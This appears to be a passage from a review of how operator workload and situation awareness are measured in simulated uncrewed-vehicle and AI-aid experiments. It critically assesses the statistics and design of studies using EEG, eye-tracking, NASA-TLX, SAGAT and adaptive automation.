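For total SA, the combined model had an average error of 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 0.82 for models trained on randomly shuffled scores, so the signals did contain information about the scores. The 0.48 error for EEG and eye-tracking is probably optimistic, because the researchers picked those two sensors after seeing how well each performed on the same data. They doubt the models are accurate enough yet to guide a system in real time.

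A bigger limitation is that Smith and colleagues did not report accuracy for people whose data was not used in training. They withheld a fifth of the data at a time, but every participant appeared in both the training and withheld sets. They ran tests that left out one person at a time only to screen out unsuitable models during development.

A model trained and tested on the same people can score well by telling them apart. Suppose one operator has wide pupils and usually answers 80% of questions correctly, while another has narrow pupils and usually answers 50%. A model trained on some of their answers will learn that wide pupils go with good SA, and it will predict their remaining scores fairly well. But it may be completely wrong about a third operator with wide pupils and poor SA, and it may fail to detect when the first operator loses track of the situation. If stable differences between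 people accounted for 40% of the variation in scores, a model that only distinguished between them could reach a Q² of about 0.4.

It is unclear how much this inflated the results. Comparison with shuffled scores cannot show the amount, because shuffling also breaks the link between each person and their usual score. Each score was also an average of three successive freezes, so a withheld score could share two of its three freezes with a score in the training data.

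In the invented trial, the testers could train a model on eleven operators, predict the SA of the twelfth, and repeat this for each of the other operators. If the predictions were accurate, the armed forces could put the sensors on a new operator and start work. If the model worked only for people in its training data, every new operator would first have to sit through a session of freezes and questions. That might be acceptable for a few test pilots, but it would remove much of the benefit for a large force. The testers should also check whether the model detects changes within each operator, because an adaptive aid would respond to those changes.

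In *Multimodal approach to situation awareness classification using physiological sensors*, Shen, Clark and colleagues (2026) used data from the same 31 people for an easier problem, classifying SA as high or low. They tested their models on unseen data, but it may have come from people whose other data was used in training. For level 3 SA (projection), the models were not significantly better than always giving the same answer, whereas in the earlier analysis projection was the easiest of the three levels to predict. This disagreement is a reason not to rely on claims that sensors detect one level of SA better than another. Both analyses found EEG and eye-tracking the most useful.

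### EEG and fNIRS compared

Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, tested whether brain signals track SA separately from workload. They collected EEG from 29 people and fNIRS from 24, including 18 who provided both. Participants did a similar set of piloting tasks at three levels of difficulty and monitored automation that did the work for them. The researchers measured workload with the NASA-TLX and SA with SAGAT, which one of them, Mica Endsley, developed.

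The EEG measure was the engagement index, which is beta activity (about 13 to 30 cycles per second) divided by the sum of theta and alpha activity. It predicted SA even after the analysis accounted for workload, difficulty, performance and differences between people. The fNIRS signals did not correlate with SA, although one of them predicted performance. SAGAT scores were about half as high when people monitored the automation as when they did the tasks themselves.

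EEG also distinguished active work from monitoring with 76% accuracy, but this figure does not measure how well it identified good or poor SA. A real system would not need EEG to tell active work from monitoring, because it would already have a record of whether its automation was on. It is unclear from the published abstract whether the researchers tested the model on people whose data were not used to train it.

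It is also uncertain what the engagement index measures. According to *Neuroergonomic Attention Assessment in Safety-Critical Tasks*, researchers have used it to detect focused attention, loss of vigilance and mental workload. Festa and colleagues' statistical controls make workload a less likely explanation for their result, but the index could still predict SAGAT scores by tracking attention, because more attentive people usually know more about the situation.

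Small samples make all these results less certain. In *Physiological sensing for situational awareness*, Sekkati, Lam and colleagues (2026) note that most datasets on SA include fewer than 30 people and come from controlled laboratory tasks. They consider eye movements the best-supported signal for perception and comprehension. Heart and skin signals respond to workload and stress, but the evidence that they reveal SA is mixed.

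### Using gaze to change the display

An eye-tracker can also control what the operator sees. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested this with 25 students, most with military ties. Each student acted as a mission commander protecting a convoy with the help of three simulated uncrewed aircraft. The display showed a message, changed a colour or flashed a red box only if the student had not looked at an important change, such as the loss of an aircraft, within three seconds.

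Each student did one mission with the cues and one without. A score out of 100 combined the convoy's remaining health, the time taken and the number of late air strikes reported. On average, scores were higher with the cues (p = 0.013). But the improvement appeared only among students who did the mission without cues first (p < 0.001). Those who started with the cues did about equally well in both missions (p = 0.77).

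Jei and colleagues suggest that the cues may help most once people have some experience. A simpler explanation is that the cues and practice helped by about the same amount. Students who got the cues second would then gain from both at once, while for those who got them first, the two benefits would cancel out. Both explanations fit the data, but comparing separate groups of experienced and inexperienced people would help to show which is right.

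It is less clear how the cues helped. In interviews, 88% of students said they had not noticed them. The cues did not significantly shorten the time to the first decision after an interruption. Students spent less time looking at the convoy's health bar when they had the cues (a median of 13.2 seconds, compared with 19.0 without them), but this may be because the convoy was taking less damage. The experimenters did not collect workload ratings or ask SA questions, so the study cannot show whether the cues changed workload or SA.

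The study also compared gaze-dependent cues with no cues. An ordinary alert after every important change might have worked just as well without an eye-tracker. Testing this would require a third condition in which everyone received the same cues, wherever they were looking. Eye-tracking also has a practical drawback, since the experimenters had to exclude one mission for each of two students because they could not calibrate the eye-tracker.

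To control a display in this way, the system only needs to know where the operator is looking, so it does not require a model of SA. But it assumes that looking is enough, so it withholds help from an operator who looks at a warning without taking it in. It may also distract someone who learned about the change from a colleague. Testers who use gaze only as a measurement can partly average out such errors over many missions, but when gaze controls the display, each error affects what the operator sees at that moment. Sekkati and colleagues therefore recommend that systems respond to estimates of an operator's SA with gradual, reversible changes.

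An eye-tracker can both control the display and record how the operator responds, as it did in this experiment, but this makes the recordings harder to interpret. A flashing box attracts the eyes, so operators may look at it longer because it flashes rather than because they are monitoring better. If the testers in the invented trial added such cues, they would need to judge the cues by something other than gaze, such as SAGAT questions or the number of fuel warnings that operators handled in time.

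## Whether the measures agree with each other and predict performance

Few trials use all four kinds of measure, so testers need to know whether the ones they leave out would have led to the same conclusion. If workload is a single quantity, a change that raises it should raise workload ratings, slow replies on a secondary task and alter physiological signals. Matthews and colleagues add that the measures should correlate across people and over time within each person. For example, operators who report higher workload should tend to reply more slowly.

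The link with performance on the main task can be weaker. If the task is very easy, everyone does well however hard they work. Extra effort also won't help people find targets in images that are too blurred to show them. Matthews and colleagues expect workload to be related to performance mainly on moderately difficult tasks, where people's mental resources limit how well they do.

### A test with five sensors

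*Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial* (Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of whether workload measures agree, using a simulated uncrewed ground vehicle. The team published a fuller analysis in 2015. The 150 participants watched the vehicle's video for threatening people and monitored a map for changes in the symbols for friendly and enemy forces. They did one task in some of the four scenarios and both at once in the others.

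Participants rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, and the researchers monitored them with five kinds of sensor: EEG, fNIRS, a heart monitor, an eye-tracker and an ultrasound probe that measured the speed of blood flow in a brain artery. They took twelve readings of each signal under different conditions. The readings were consistent, so a person with high heart rate variability in one condition tended to have high variability in the others.

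Several measures were also sensitive to the task. Ratings were higher for watching the map than for watching the video, and higher for both jobs than for one. Watching the map also raised theta activity in the EEG, lowered HRV and raised blood oxygen at the front of the brain, all usual signs of higher workload. Adding the second job shortened people's fixations but changed none of these three signals, so a tester with only a heart monitor would have concluded that it added no workload.

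The researchers then used factor analysis, which identifies groups of measures that vary together across people. They found several factors, each tied to a single kind of sensor, rather than a general workload factor linking ratings with heart, eye and brain measures. Correlations between the NASA-TLX and the physiological signals were barely more common than expected by chance.

Random error is an unlikely explanation. Error weakens a correlation by a known amount:

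observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Two measures of exactly the same quantity, each with a reliability of 0.8, would correlate at 0.8. With 150 people, any correlation beyond about ±0.16 is statistically significant, so the study could have detected a much weaker link.

Two of the measures showed one sign of agreement. When the researchers analysed how much each person's signals changed between low and high workload, rather than the signals' levels, changes in HRV and in frontal blood oxygen went together. They interpreted this as a sign of effort, which is much narrower than overall workload because it links only these two measures.

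The pattern of signals also differs between tasks. Matthews and colleagues describe four simulator studies in which every increase in demand raised ratings and at least one physiological measure, but rarely the same physiological measures. In one of them, 81 people did three jobs in a simulated nuclear control room. Detecting changes in the gauges was the hardest job according to their ratings but the easiest according to the EEG. Based on heart rate and blood flow, checking the controls was the hardest.

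In another study, the experimenters increased the number of simulated drones from two to six and cut the time available. Workload ratings rose, as expected, but so did heart rate variability (HRV), which usually falls as workload increases. This may be because HRV also rises when people try to control their emotions, and the drone task was designed to be stressful.

Matthews and colleagues acknowledge that other studies have found that ratings, physiological signals and secondary tasks agree, and that the evidence may be stronger when researchers follow the same person over time. But they argue that a single underlying quantity should show up fairly consistently across different kinds of task, and that it does not.

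### Why averages can work when individual scores don't

Measures can fail to correlate across people and still agree about which of two systems is more demanding. These invented figures show four of the twelve operators in the invented trial:

| Operator | NASA-TLX, without aid → with aid | Pupil diameter (mm), without aid → with aid |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 → 30 | 4.4 → 4.3 |
| B | 50 → 40 | 3.6 → 3.5 |
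| C | 70 → 60 | 3.6 → 3.5 |
| D | 80 → 70 | 4.4 → 4.3 |
| Average | 60 → 50 | 4.0 → 3.9 |

Pupil width and workload ratings both fall for every operator when the aid is on, so both indicate that the aid lowers workload. But the correlation between them across operators is exactly zero in each mission. For example, operators A and D have equally wide pupils but ratings 40 points apart. Some people naturally have wide pupils and some habitually give high ratings, and these need not be the same people.

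Real data are noisier than this. In the first section, ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and an operator's two ratings correlate at 0.7. With those figures, the difference between one operator's two ratings has a standard deviation of √(2 × 20² × 0.3) = 15.5 points. If the aid truly lowers everyone's workload by 10 points, about a quarter of operators will still give a higher rating with it, so three of the twelve might appear worse off. The average difference across all twelve has a standard error of only 4.5 points, because the errors partly cancel out.

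How much the missing general factor matters therefore depends on the testers' purpose. They need only averages to choose between two displays, but they need accurate individual scores to identify an operator who is about to be overloaded or decide who can handle a fourth aircraft. Reinerman-Jones and colleagues advise caution when assessing individuals.

### When ratings and performance move apart

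Averages can still mislead if two measures move in opposite directions, which is called dissociation. Yei-Yu Yeh and Christopher Wickens published the best-known analysis of this problem in 1988. According to Matthews and colleagues' summary of the findings, ratings respond more to the number of tasks a person is doing than to how much those tasks compete for the same mental resources or how hard a response is to carry out.

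This could lead testers in the invented trial to choose the wrong design. With display A, operators have one job, finding vehicles in poor images. They rate the workload 45 and find 60% of the vehicles. With display B, the images are better, but operators also have to acknowledge spoken reports. They find 85% of the vehicles but rate the workload 60 because they now have two jobs. The reports take little away from the visual search because they use different resources. A tester who went by the ratings would choose A, even though operators perform better with B.

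B is probably the better choice, but the higher rating is still worth investigating. It may mean only that two jobs feel like more work than one, or it may mean that operators have less spare capacity for an emergency. Testers could find out by simulating an emergency, such as a lost data link, with each display.

Motivation can also make workload ratings a poor guide to performance. When a task is engaging, people may work harder and perform better, so workload and performance rise together. Matthews and colleagues note this of tasks that resemble video games. They also describe a driving simulator study in which people drove considerably faster when the lanes were wider but reported less effort, apparently because they rated the road instead of their own driving.

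### How well ratings predict performance

Matthews and colleagues collected correlations between the NASA-TLX and ten measures of performance, from seven groups of 101 to 342 people. All the tasks demanded attention, so workload ought to have mattered. But only four of the ten correlations showed significantly worse performance among people who reported a higher overall workload. These are some of the results, with an asterisk for statistical significance:

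| Task | People | Overall workload | Rating of own performance (high = poor) | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicle: noticing changes on the map | 150 | −0.23* | −0.23* | 0.01 |
| Ground vehicle: spotting threats in the video | 150 | −0.02 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Watching for signals for 36 minutes | 187 | −0.12 | −0.37* | 0.24* |
| Arithmetic during a memory test | 112 | −0.35* | −0.42* | 0.06 |

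A correlation of −0.23 means that workload ratings accounted for about 5% of the variation in how well people noticed changes on the map. If we picked two operators at random and guessed that the one with the lower workload rating would notice changes better, we would be right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The ratings would not help us predict which operator would be better at spotting threats.

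The signal-watching task shows one reason for the weak results. People who thought they had done badly usually had, while people who reported more effort tended to have done better. Both answers raise the workload score, so their opposite relationships with performance partly cancel out.

Participants' ratings of their own performance did better, with seven of the ten correlations significant, but this does not show that the ratings predict performance. Someone who has just missed several signals may know it and rate themselves accordingly. To show prediction, testers would have to compare the ratings with performance on a later mission.

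Combining measures can improve predictions of performance. In a further analysis of the ground-vehicle data, four questionnaire scores and three physiological signals together explained 40% of the variation in how well participants noticed changes on the map. Adding the physiological signals to the questionnaires raised the share explained by 8 percentage points, and adding the questionnaires to the signals raised it by 20, so each set added information the other lacked. This is why measures that don't correlate with each other can be more useful together.

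The 40% is probably optimistic, because the researchers built the formula from signals that had correlated with performance in the same data and did not test it on new people. No physiological signal correlated with spotting threats, the other half of the job, so the formula wouldn't transfer even within the same job.

### Whether situation awareness predicts performance

Armed forces often assume that better SA means better performance. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* reports that maintaining or improving SA is a common requirement for systems under test, and that higher SA goes with better performance and fewer errors. If that link is weak, a system could meet the requirement without improving performance.

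Bakdash and five colleagues conducted the largest analysis of whether situation awareness (SA) predicts performance. They gathered 678 correlations between the two from 77 papers, covering ten measures of SA. The average correlation was 0.26, so SA scores typically accounted for about 7% of the variation in performance. The plausible range for an individual correlation was −0.15 to 0.60. If that is a 95% range, roughly one correlation in ten would be below zero and one in ten above 0.5. The researchers concluded that improving SA may not meaningfully improve performance, and that major theories of SA may need revision.

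A later meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), combined 87 studies and found a moderate positive association. This is compatible with the earlier result, since many researchers call a correlation of 0.3 moderate.

Mica Endsley had already given a reason to expect weak average correlations between SA and performance: "Not all SA is relevant to all performance measures" (quoted in Bakdash and colleagues' critique of her work). In the invented trial, knowing how much fuel each aircraft has left should help an operator bring them all home, but it won't help the operator recognise a truck. Suppose half of the correlations in a meta-analysis come from relevant pairs, such as fuel knowledge and aircraft returned, and average 0.5, while the other half come from irrelevant pairs and average zero. The overall average would be 0.25, close to what Bakdash's team found,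 even though SA was strongly related to performance where it was relevant.

Bakdash and colleagues accept that SA needn't predict everything, but they object that Endsley decided which correlations were relevant by looking at which were significant. That way, no result could count against the theory, because any weak correlation could be dismissed as irrelevant. For a fair test, researchers would have to say beforehand which questions should predict which outcomes. If the fuel questions then predicted safe returns but not vehicle sightings, Endsley would have a strong case.

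There are other reasons why a weak average does not refute the idea of SA:

- Measurement error: if SA scores have a reliability of 0.5 and performance scores 0.7, a true correlation of 0.44 will appear as 0.26.
- Too little variation: if all twelve operators always know their fuel levels, fuel awareness can't explain why some perform better than others. They might still lose aircraft if the gauges failed.
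- Decisions and actions: an operator can understand the situation perfectly and still choose badly, or choose well and type the wrong coordinates. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, strongly endorses the concept but stresses this difference between knowing and acting.

But the correlation could also exaggerate the benefit of SA. Alert, capable people tend to do well on both the SA questions and the task, which would produce a positive correlation even if knowing more had no effect on their performance. To find out whether better SA causes better performance, testers have to change what operators know, for example by giving some of them a clearer display, and see whether performance changes.

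The average is therefore poor evidence against SA as a concept, but it is good evidence against the common practice of inferring performance from SA scores. A display that raises SAGAT scores by 10 points may not reduce the number of aircraft lost, so testers need to measure both.

### Whether measures of situation awareness agree with each other

People's ratings of their own SA agree poorly with their answers to factual questions. In Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis, a few studies found moderate correlations between SART ratings and SAGAT or SPAM scores, but most found no significant correlation. Endsley concluded that self-ratings reflect people's workload and their confidence in their SA more than the SA itself.

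A disagreement between two measures does not show which one is wrong, and Endsley, who created SAGAT, had an interest in the answer. But one of the studies supports this interpretation. It used a test called QUASA, in which people answer factual questions and rate their confidence in each answer. People who gave themselves higher SART ratings were more confident but less accurate. Success may also distort SART ratings, because people whose mission went well are likely to assume they understood it.

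SA and workload don't have a fixed relationship either. Endsley and colleagues found that SA fell on average as workload rose, but people differed widely. They measured workload with ratings and with a secondary task. SA correlated with only one of these measures for half of the participants, with neither for another 30%, and with both for about 20%. Some of this variation may be noise, since each person contributes only a limited number of observations, but it means that testers can't infer an operator's SA from their workload.

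### Are workload and situation awareness real?

Researchers were arguing about whether workload and SA are sound scientific concepts before most of this evidence existed. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued that many ideas in the field are everyday notions presented as scientific ones. Their main example was complacency, the supposed tendency of operators to relax when automation is doing the work. They objected that such ideas replace one label with another instead of breaking behaviour down into measurable parts, that nobody can prove them wrong, and that people apply them far beyond the situations they were meant for.

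Accident reports show why the first two charges are reasonable. If an operator in the invented trial lets an aircraft run out of fuel, an investigator might blame a loss of SA. But if the only evidence for that loss is the empty tank, "loss of SA" is just another name for the accident, and no finding could contradict it. It would be more useful to know that the operator had not looked at the fuel gauge for six minutes because the video filled the screen.

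Dekker and Hollnagel therefore proposed studying the characteristics of human performance instead of uncertain states of mind. In the invented trial, testers could record how long each aircraft goes unchecked and how quickly operators respond to a low-fuel warning, without deciding whether these figures represent SA. The control-room simulator results strengthen this case, because which job came out with the highest workload depended entirely on the instrument.

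Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supports workload, SA and trust in automation as separate concepts. Researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and ratings, and combine these measures with computer models to predict how people and systems will perform. They also rejected the claim that nobody can prove such ideas wrong. For example, some results of the 2003 drone experiment contradicted a simple reading of multiple resource theory.

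Their best argument is that workload and SA are distinct from performance, so operators can be close to their limit even when the mission score is good. A tester who follows Dekker and Hollnagel could respond by staging emergencies until operators reach that limit, but no trial can stage every emergency. Testers need some idea of operators' spare capacity to predict what will happen in the emergencies they don't stage.

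The missing general factor is a smaller problem for this position than it first appears, because Wickens's own theory divides mental resources into several kinds and so does not predict that every measure will rise at once. The theory does make a single workload score harder to justify, since someone who accepts several kinds of resource should say which of them is running short.

Joost de Winter took a third view in *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* (2014). On this view, a NASA-TLX score is the result of filling in a particular form in a particular way. It needn't correspond to any one quantity in the mind, and should be judged by whether it predicts something important. Matthews and colleagues give the example of a quality-of-life questionnaire whose total could help predict suicide risk, even though it combines things as different as health,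 friendships and work.

This lets testers avoid a philosophical argument, but they must still show that their measure predicts something, and the correlations above are a modest start. It also makes results harder to extend. Suppose testers find that operators who score above 60 with four aircraft usually lose one in the next mission. That is a useful warning for similar missions, but without a theory of what the score represents, testers have no reason to expect the same limit to hold with eight aircraft or a new display. They would have to test it again.

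Matthews and De Winter, who wrote the 2019 paper with Peter Hancock, set out both this view and an alternative, which is that ratings may measure something real: how taxed people feel. That feeling depends on their goals and standards as well as on the task. A soldier who expected a hard day may rate the same mission lower than one who expected an easy one. Under the alternative view, if the aid in the invented trial lowered ratings by 10 points but left reply times on the secondary task unchanged, the testers could report that operators felt less taxed without claiming that the aid had given them more spare capacity.

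## Simulator experiments with uncrewed vehicles and AI aids

In a simulator, experimenters can change one thing about an operator's job, such as the number of vehicles or the help software gives, and keep the rest of the mission the same. They know where every vehicle and threat is, and they can stage the same emergency for every operator. Most of these experiments report some benefit from automation or AI, but few measure workload, SA and performance together, so a gain on one may hide a loss on another.

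### Number and type of vehicles

Adding vehicles usually raises workload, as Boehm and colleagues found when they increased the fleet from three simulated aircraft to seven. But the US Air Force can't infer from that result whether a pilot could direct eight Collaborative Combat Aircraft, because workload depends on how often each vehicle needs attention. In the experiment, each aircraft needed refuelling every 15 to 20 seconds, so an operator with seven had to refuel one every two or three seconds. If each aircraft needed a decision only every two minutes, an operator with seven would make a decision about every 17 seconds, which is less demanding than managing three aircraft in the experiment. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme (2009) therefore proposed modelling the operator and vehicles together to predict how changes in the team or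 the design would affect performance. Testers could check such a model by fitting it to missions with four and six vehicles and seeing whether it predicts the results with eight.

The type of vehicle may matter too. In a study published in October 2026, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, asked 18 students and research staff to monitor either a self-driving ground vehicle or a drone, one at a time. After about ten quiet seconds, a tone sounded and up to three other vehicles converged on it from about 50 metres away. Participants then reported how many there were, where they came from and in what order. They followed events through four camera views, through a vest that vibrated in a place corresponding to each hazard's direction, or through both. Everyone did all six combinations three times,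 and rated their SA on SART and their workload on the NASA-TLX after each trial. The average scores were as follows (the workload scores appear to be out of 10):

| Source of information | SART, ground → drone | NASA-TLX, ground → drone |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 21.3 → 16.0 | 4.7 → 5.4 |
| Vest only | 23.7 → 21.5 | 4.6 → 5.5 |
| Cameras and vest | 25.5 → 21.5 | 4.8 → 5.8 |

Participants reported significantly lower SA (p = 0.017) and higher workload (p < 0.001) with the drone than with the ground vehicle. But hazards could approach the drone from 14 positions at three heights, and the ground vehicle from eight positions, all at the same height, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of monitoring an aircraft from that of having more places to watch. The researchers also did not systematically balance which vehicle people monitored first.

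The vest raised SART scores without significantly changing workload, even when the screens were off. However, SART subtracts the demand of the situation from the other ratings, so a higher score does not necessarily mean better understanding. In the drone trials, the average score was 5.54 points higher with the vest alone than with the cameras alone. Of this, 3.27 points came from lower ratings of demand, 1.95 from higher ratings of understanding and 0.32 from higher ratings of available attention. Across both vehicles, the vest alone did not significantly improve understanding (p = 0.092), though the vest and cameras together did (p = 0.009).

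The spoken reports could have shown whether people with the vest knew more about the hazards. Wang and colleagues published the ratings but not the accuracy of the reports, so the vest may mainly have made people feel better informed.

### Help that adjusts to the operator

Adaptive automation changes how much help it gives during a mission. The trigger can be an event (such as an attack), a drop in the operator's performance, a physiological signal or a model's estimate of workload. It is meant to help operators when they are overloaded without leaving them idle the rest of the time.

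Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, used performance as the trigger for adaptive automation. Participants flew five-minute reconnaissance missions in which they identified targets found by a drone, instructed a ground vehicle that stopped seven times, and listened for their call sign on the radio. They also answered four yes-or-no questions about the situation. Eight times per mission, an icon on the map jumped to a new position, and participants were supposed to press the space bar if they noticed.

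In an initial experiment without automation, 16 young adults noticed 35% of the jumps while working on the drone's targets. They noticed only 13% when the ground vehicle's status bar flashed at the same moment. Increasing the number of targets from 10 to 20 reduced detection from 42% to 28% when nothing flashed. The spoken questions were less sensitive, since scores did not change significantly with mission difficulty. People averaged 2.67 correct answers out of 4, where guessing would have averaged 2.

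Another 16 people did the missions under three conditions: without an aid, with target-recognition software that always came on halfway through, and with the same software that came on halfway through only if they had noticed fewer than half of the jumps so far. Compared with having no aid, both versions improved change detection and SA and lowered workload. The adaptive version improved change detection and lowered workload significantly more than the fixed version did.

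The adaptive aid's advantage is not good evidence for adapting to the operator, because the software hardly adapted. So few people met the threshold for going without the aid that it came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions. In those 60, it came on at the same point and did the same job as the fixed version. The results were also the same when the researchers excluded the people who had sometimes gone without it. Withholding help from people who didn't need it therefore cannot explain the advantage, and the actual cause is unclear. A more informative experiment would set a threshold that about half the operators met, and compare that adaptive aid with one that came on equally often but at times unrelated to performance.

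The experiment is better evidence for the aid itself. When the software identified the drone's targets, people noticed more changes elsewhere on the map. They still had to monitor its results, because they needed the targets' positions to answer questions and, at the end, to choose a route for a platoon.

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested two ways for adaptive software to take tasks from an operator and give them back. The 24 US Army aviators in the study had to track a target with a joystick, respond to warning lights, tune radios and balance fuel between tanks, all at once. A model estimated their workload from the tasks under way rather than from physiological sensors. When the estimate exceeded a set threshold, the software either took over a task or suggested that the aviator hand it over.

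On SAGAT questions during the missions, aviators scored about 0.84 out of 1 for comprehension when they made the decision and 0.64 when the software took over (p < 0.001). One comprehension question was about which tasks had recently been automated, which people probably remember better if they switched on the automation themselves. Their perception scores were lower when they made the decision (0.56 against 0.64, p = 0.020). NASA-TLX ratings did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that deciding made the job feel harder.

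### Combining workload and performance in one score

Software can also suggest how people should divide the work. *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams* (Mullins and Fiore, 2025) studied this with 28 US soldiers in two teams of 14. Each team formed two squads of seven, and each squad operated one crewed and two robotic combat vehicles, similar to the future armoured section that Huang and colleagues describe. The teams fought ten simulated missions over five days.

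In half of the missions, software alerted the soldiers when swapping tasks or beginning a planned manoeuvre might help. They could then use a tool to reassign tasks, so that someone driving a robotic vehicle could keep watch for another vehicle instead. The gunners had automatic target recognition in every mission, so the experiment tested the alerts and the reassignment tool, not autonomy as a whole.

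Mullins and Fiore judged the support by a score called cognitive efficiency:

cognitive efficiency = standardised performance − standardised workload

Researchers standardise a result by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. A workload rating of 70 becomes 1 if the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 20. Here, performance was the time a team took to finish the mission, with shorter times counted as better, and workload was the NASA-TLX score without the performance subscale. A soldier who reports average workload in a mission finished one standard deviation faster than average gets an efficiency score of 1.

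Efficiency was significantly higher with the support (p < 0.001). It rose from −0.27 to −0.07 in one team and from −0.70 to 0.00 in the other. Mullins and Fiore concluded that the support improved performance by more than it increased workload. But they did not publish separate results for mission time and workload, so it is unclear whether the missions became faster or whether workload rose at all.

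An example from the invented trial shows why this matters. Suppose the testers measure how long operators take to finish the search, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and workload ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. Four very different aids would then raise efficiency by the same amount:

| Effect of the aid | Change in workload rating | Change in search time | Change in efficiency |
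|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the work easier | −10 points | None | +0.5 |
| Makes the search faster | None | −2.5 minutes | +0.5 |
| Makes the work easier but the search slower | −20 points | +2.5 minutes | +0.5 |
| Makes the search faster but the work harder | +10 points | −5 minutes | +0.5 |

A commander who had to protect a convoy quickly would reject the third aid, and one whose operators were already near their workload limit would reject the fourth. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming* (2017) found a similar trade-off in a simulation of flight dispatching, where teaming features lowered workload but people took longer to send flight plan changes.

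The score also depends on how much the results vary. If the standard deviation of search times were 2 minutes instead of 5, the third aid would lower efficiency by 0.25, even though its effects on workload and time would be the same. The formula gives one standard deviation of workload the same weight as one standard deviation of time, but no commander has agreed that the two are equally important.

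In the soldiers' experiment, all 14 members of a team also shared one mission time, so differences in efficiency between roles came entirely from the workload ratings. Commanders gained less efficiency from the support than drivers and gunners did, so their workload either fell less or rose more. Mullins and Fiore suggest that commanders had to evaluate the software's advice before passing it on. This would be an important finding about workload, but the combined score makes it hard to see.

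The shared mission times also weaken the statistical evidence. The 28 soldiers could give up to 280 workload ratings, but there were only 20 mission times. The analysis allowed for repeated ratings from the same soldier but not for teammates having the same mission time, so the p-value is probably too small. Members of the team that gained more also knew each other less well beforehand, and Mullins and Fiore think the software made up for this. With only two teams, any other difference between them could explain the result equally well.

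The researchers also analysed what the soldiers said to each other. With the support, the soldiers used a more positive tone and more words that suggest insight, such as "think". They did not use significantly more perceptual language, such as telling a teammate where the enemy was. Mullins and Fiore had proposed such language as a possible sign of better SA.

### Self-driving vehicles, detection aids and AI assistants

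Reducing one person's workload does not necessarily help the rest of the team. *Workload Distribution Across Varying Assistance Levels in Simulated Mission Drives* (Stevenson, 2025) reports an experiment with 240 people in 40 teams of six. Each team had three drivers and three lookouts in a convoy of three simulated vehicles. Everyone searched for targets such as particular vehicles or pedestrians. The lookouts also had to watch a stream of shapes on a tablet and tap when one matched a description.

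Each team did four 16-minute drives in random order: without help, with all three vehicles driving themselves, with an AI detection aid, and with both kinds of help. The aid drew a box around the target and played a sound, but only the lookout in the lead vehicle received these alerts. After each drive, participants completed a version of the NASA-TLX with the two new items that Helton and colleagues tested. Averaging the published subscale results gives these approximate scores out of 100:

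| Type of help | Drivers | Lookouts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 48 |
| Detection aid | 40 | 49 |
| Self-driving vehicles | 31 | 48 |
| Both | 33 | 49 |

Self-driving vehicles lowered the drivers' workload by about ten points and left the lookouts' unchanged. The average for the whole team fell by about five points, which could give the false impression that everyone's job had become easier.

The lookouts' ratings do not support Stevenson's argument that automation shifts more of the burden onto them. The workload gap between the two roles grew from about 7 points to 16 because the drivers' workload fell, not because the lookouts' rose. When the vehicles drove themselves, the drivers' rating for the demand of coordinating with the team fell from 60 to 45, so they may have been less involved in the search. If so, the lookouts may have done more of the searching without reporting more workload,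 or the team may have found fewer targets. The experiment's published results cover only workload, so they cannot show which happened.

The results are also weak evidence against the detection aid. If it had lowered the lead lookout's workload by 9 points and left the other two lookouts unaffected, the average for lookouts would have fallen by only 3. The lead lookout also had to confirm each target on the aid's tablet even when the aid was off, so the comparison doesn't measure any extra work the tablet itself created.

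A much smaller experiment reported better results for an AI assistant. *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues, July 2026) described a system in which a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, helps an operator coordinate a drone after a disaster. Seven people monitored a simulated mission for about five minutes with the assistant and without it. They rated three of the six NASA-TLX subscales from 1 to 5. With the assistant, average ratings fell from 2.29 to 1.43 for mental demand, from 2.43 to 1.43 for effort and from 2.86 to 1.86 for frustration.

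With seven people, one person's ratings can determine whether a result is significant. If the assistant made no difference and nobody gave tied ratings, the chance that all seven people's ratings would change in the same direction is 1 in 64 (p = 0.016). If six changed in one direction and one in the other, p would be 0.125, which is not significant. Saha and colleagues published the spread of ratings in each condition but not each person's change, so readers can't run this test. Frustration ratings fell by a total of seven points across the seven people. One person gave a rating near 5 without the assistant, and a drop to 2 would account for about three of those points.

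Practice is another possible explanation. The paper does not mention balancing the order of the two conditions. If everyone began without the assistant, they may have found the second mission easier because they already knew the controls.

Using only three subscales creates a separate problem that a larger sample would not solve. Saha and colleagues left out physical and temporal demand because they considered them the same in both conditions. But the assistant gave people extra messages to read in the same five minutes, so it could have increased time pressure. They also left out people's ratings of their own performance. If the three missing subscales had risen by as much as the other three fell, the full raw score would not have changed.

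The experiment did not measure SA or performance either. People might have reported less effort because the assistant helped them understand the mission, or because they trusted it and stopped checking the drone. They rated their trust in it at 4.64 out of 5 on average, which is consistent with both explanations. Saha and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary and advise caution.

### Explanations from the machine

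An assistant that explains its advice might let operators check that advice without much extra work. Agent transparency is how much a system shows about what it is doing, why, and what outcome it predicts. This information could improve SA, but reading it could also add to operators' workload.

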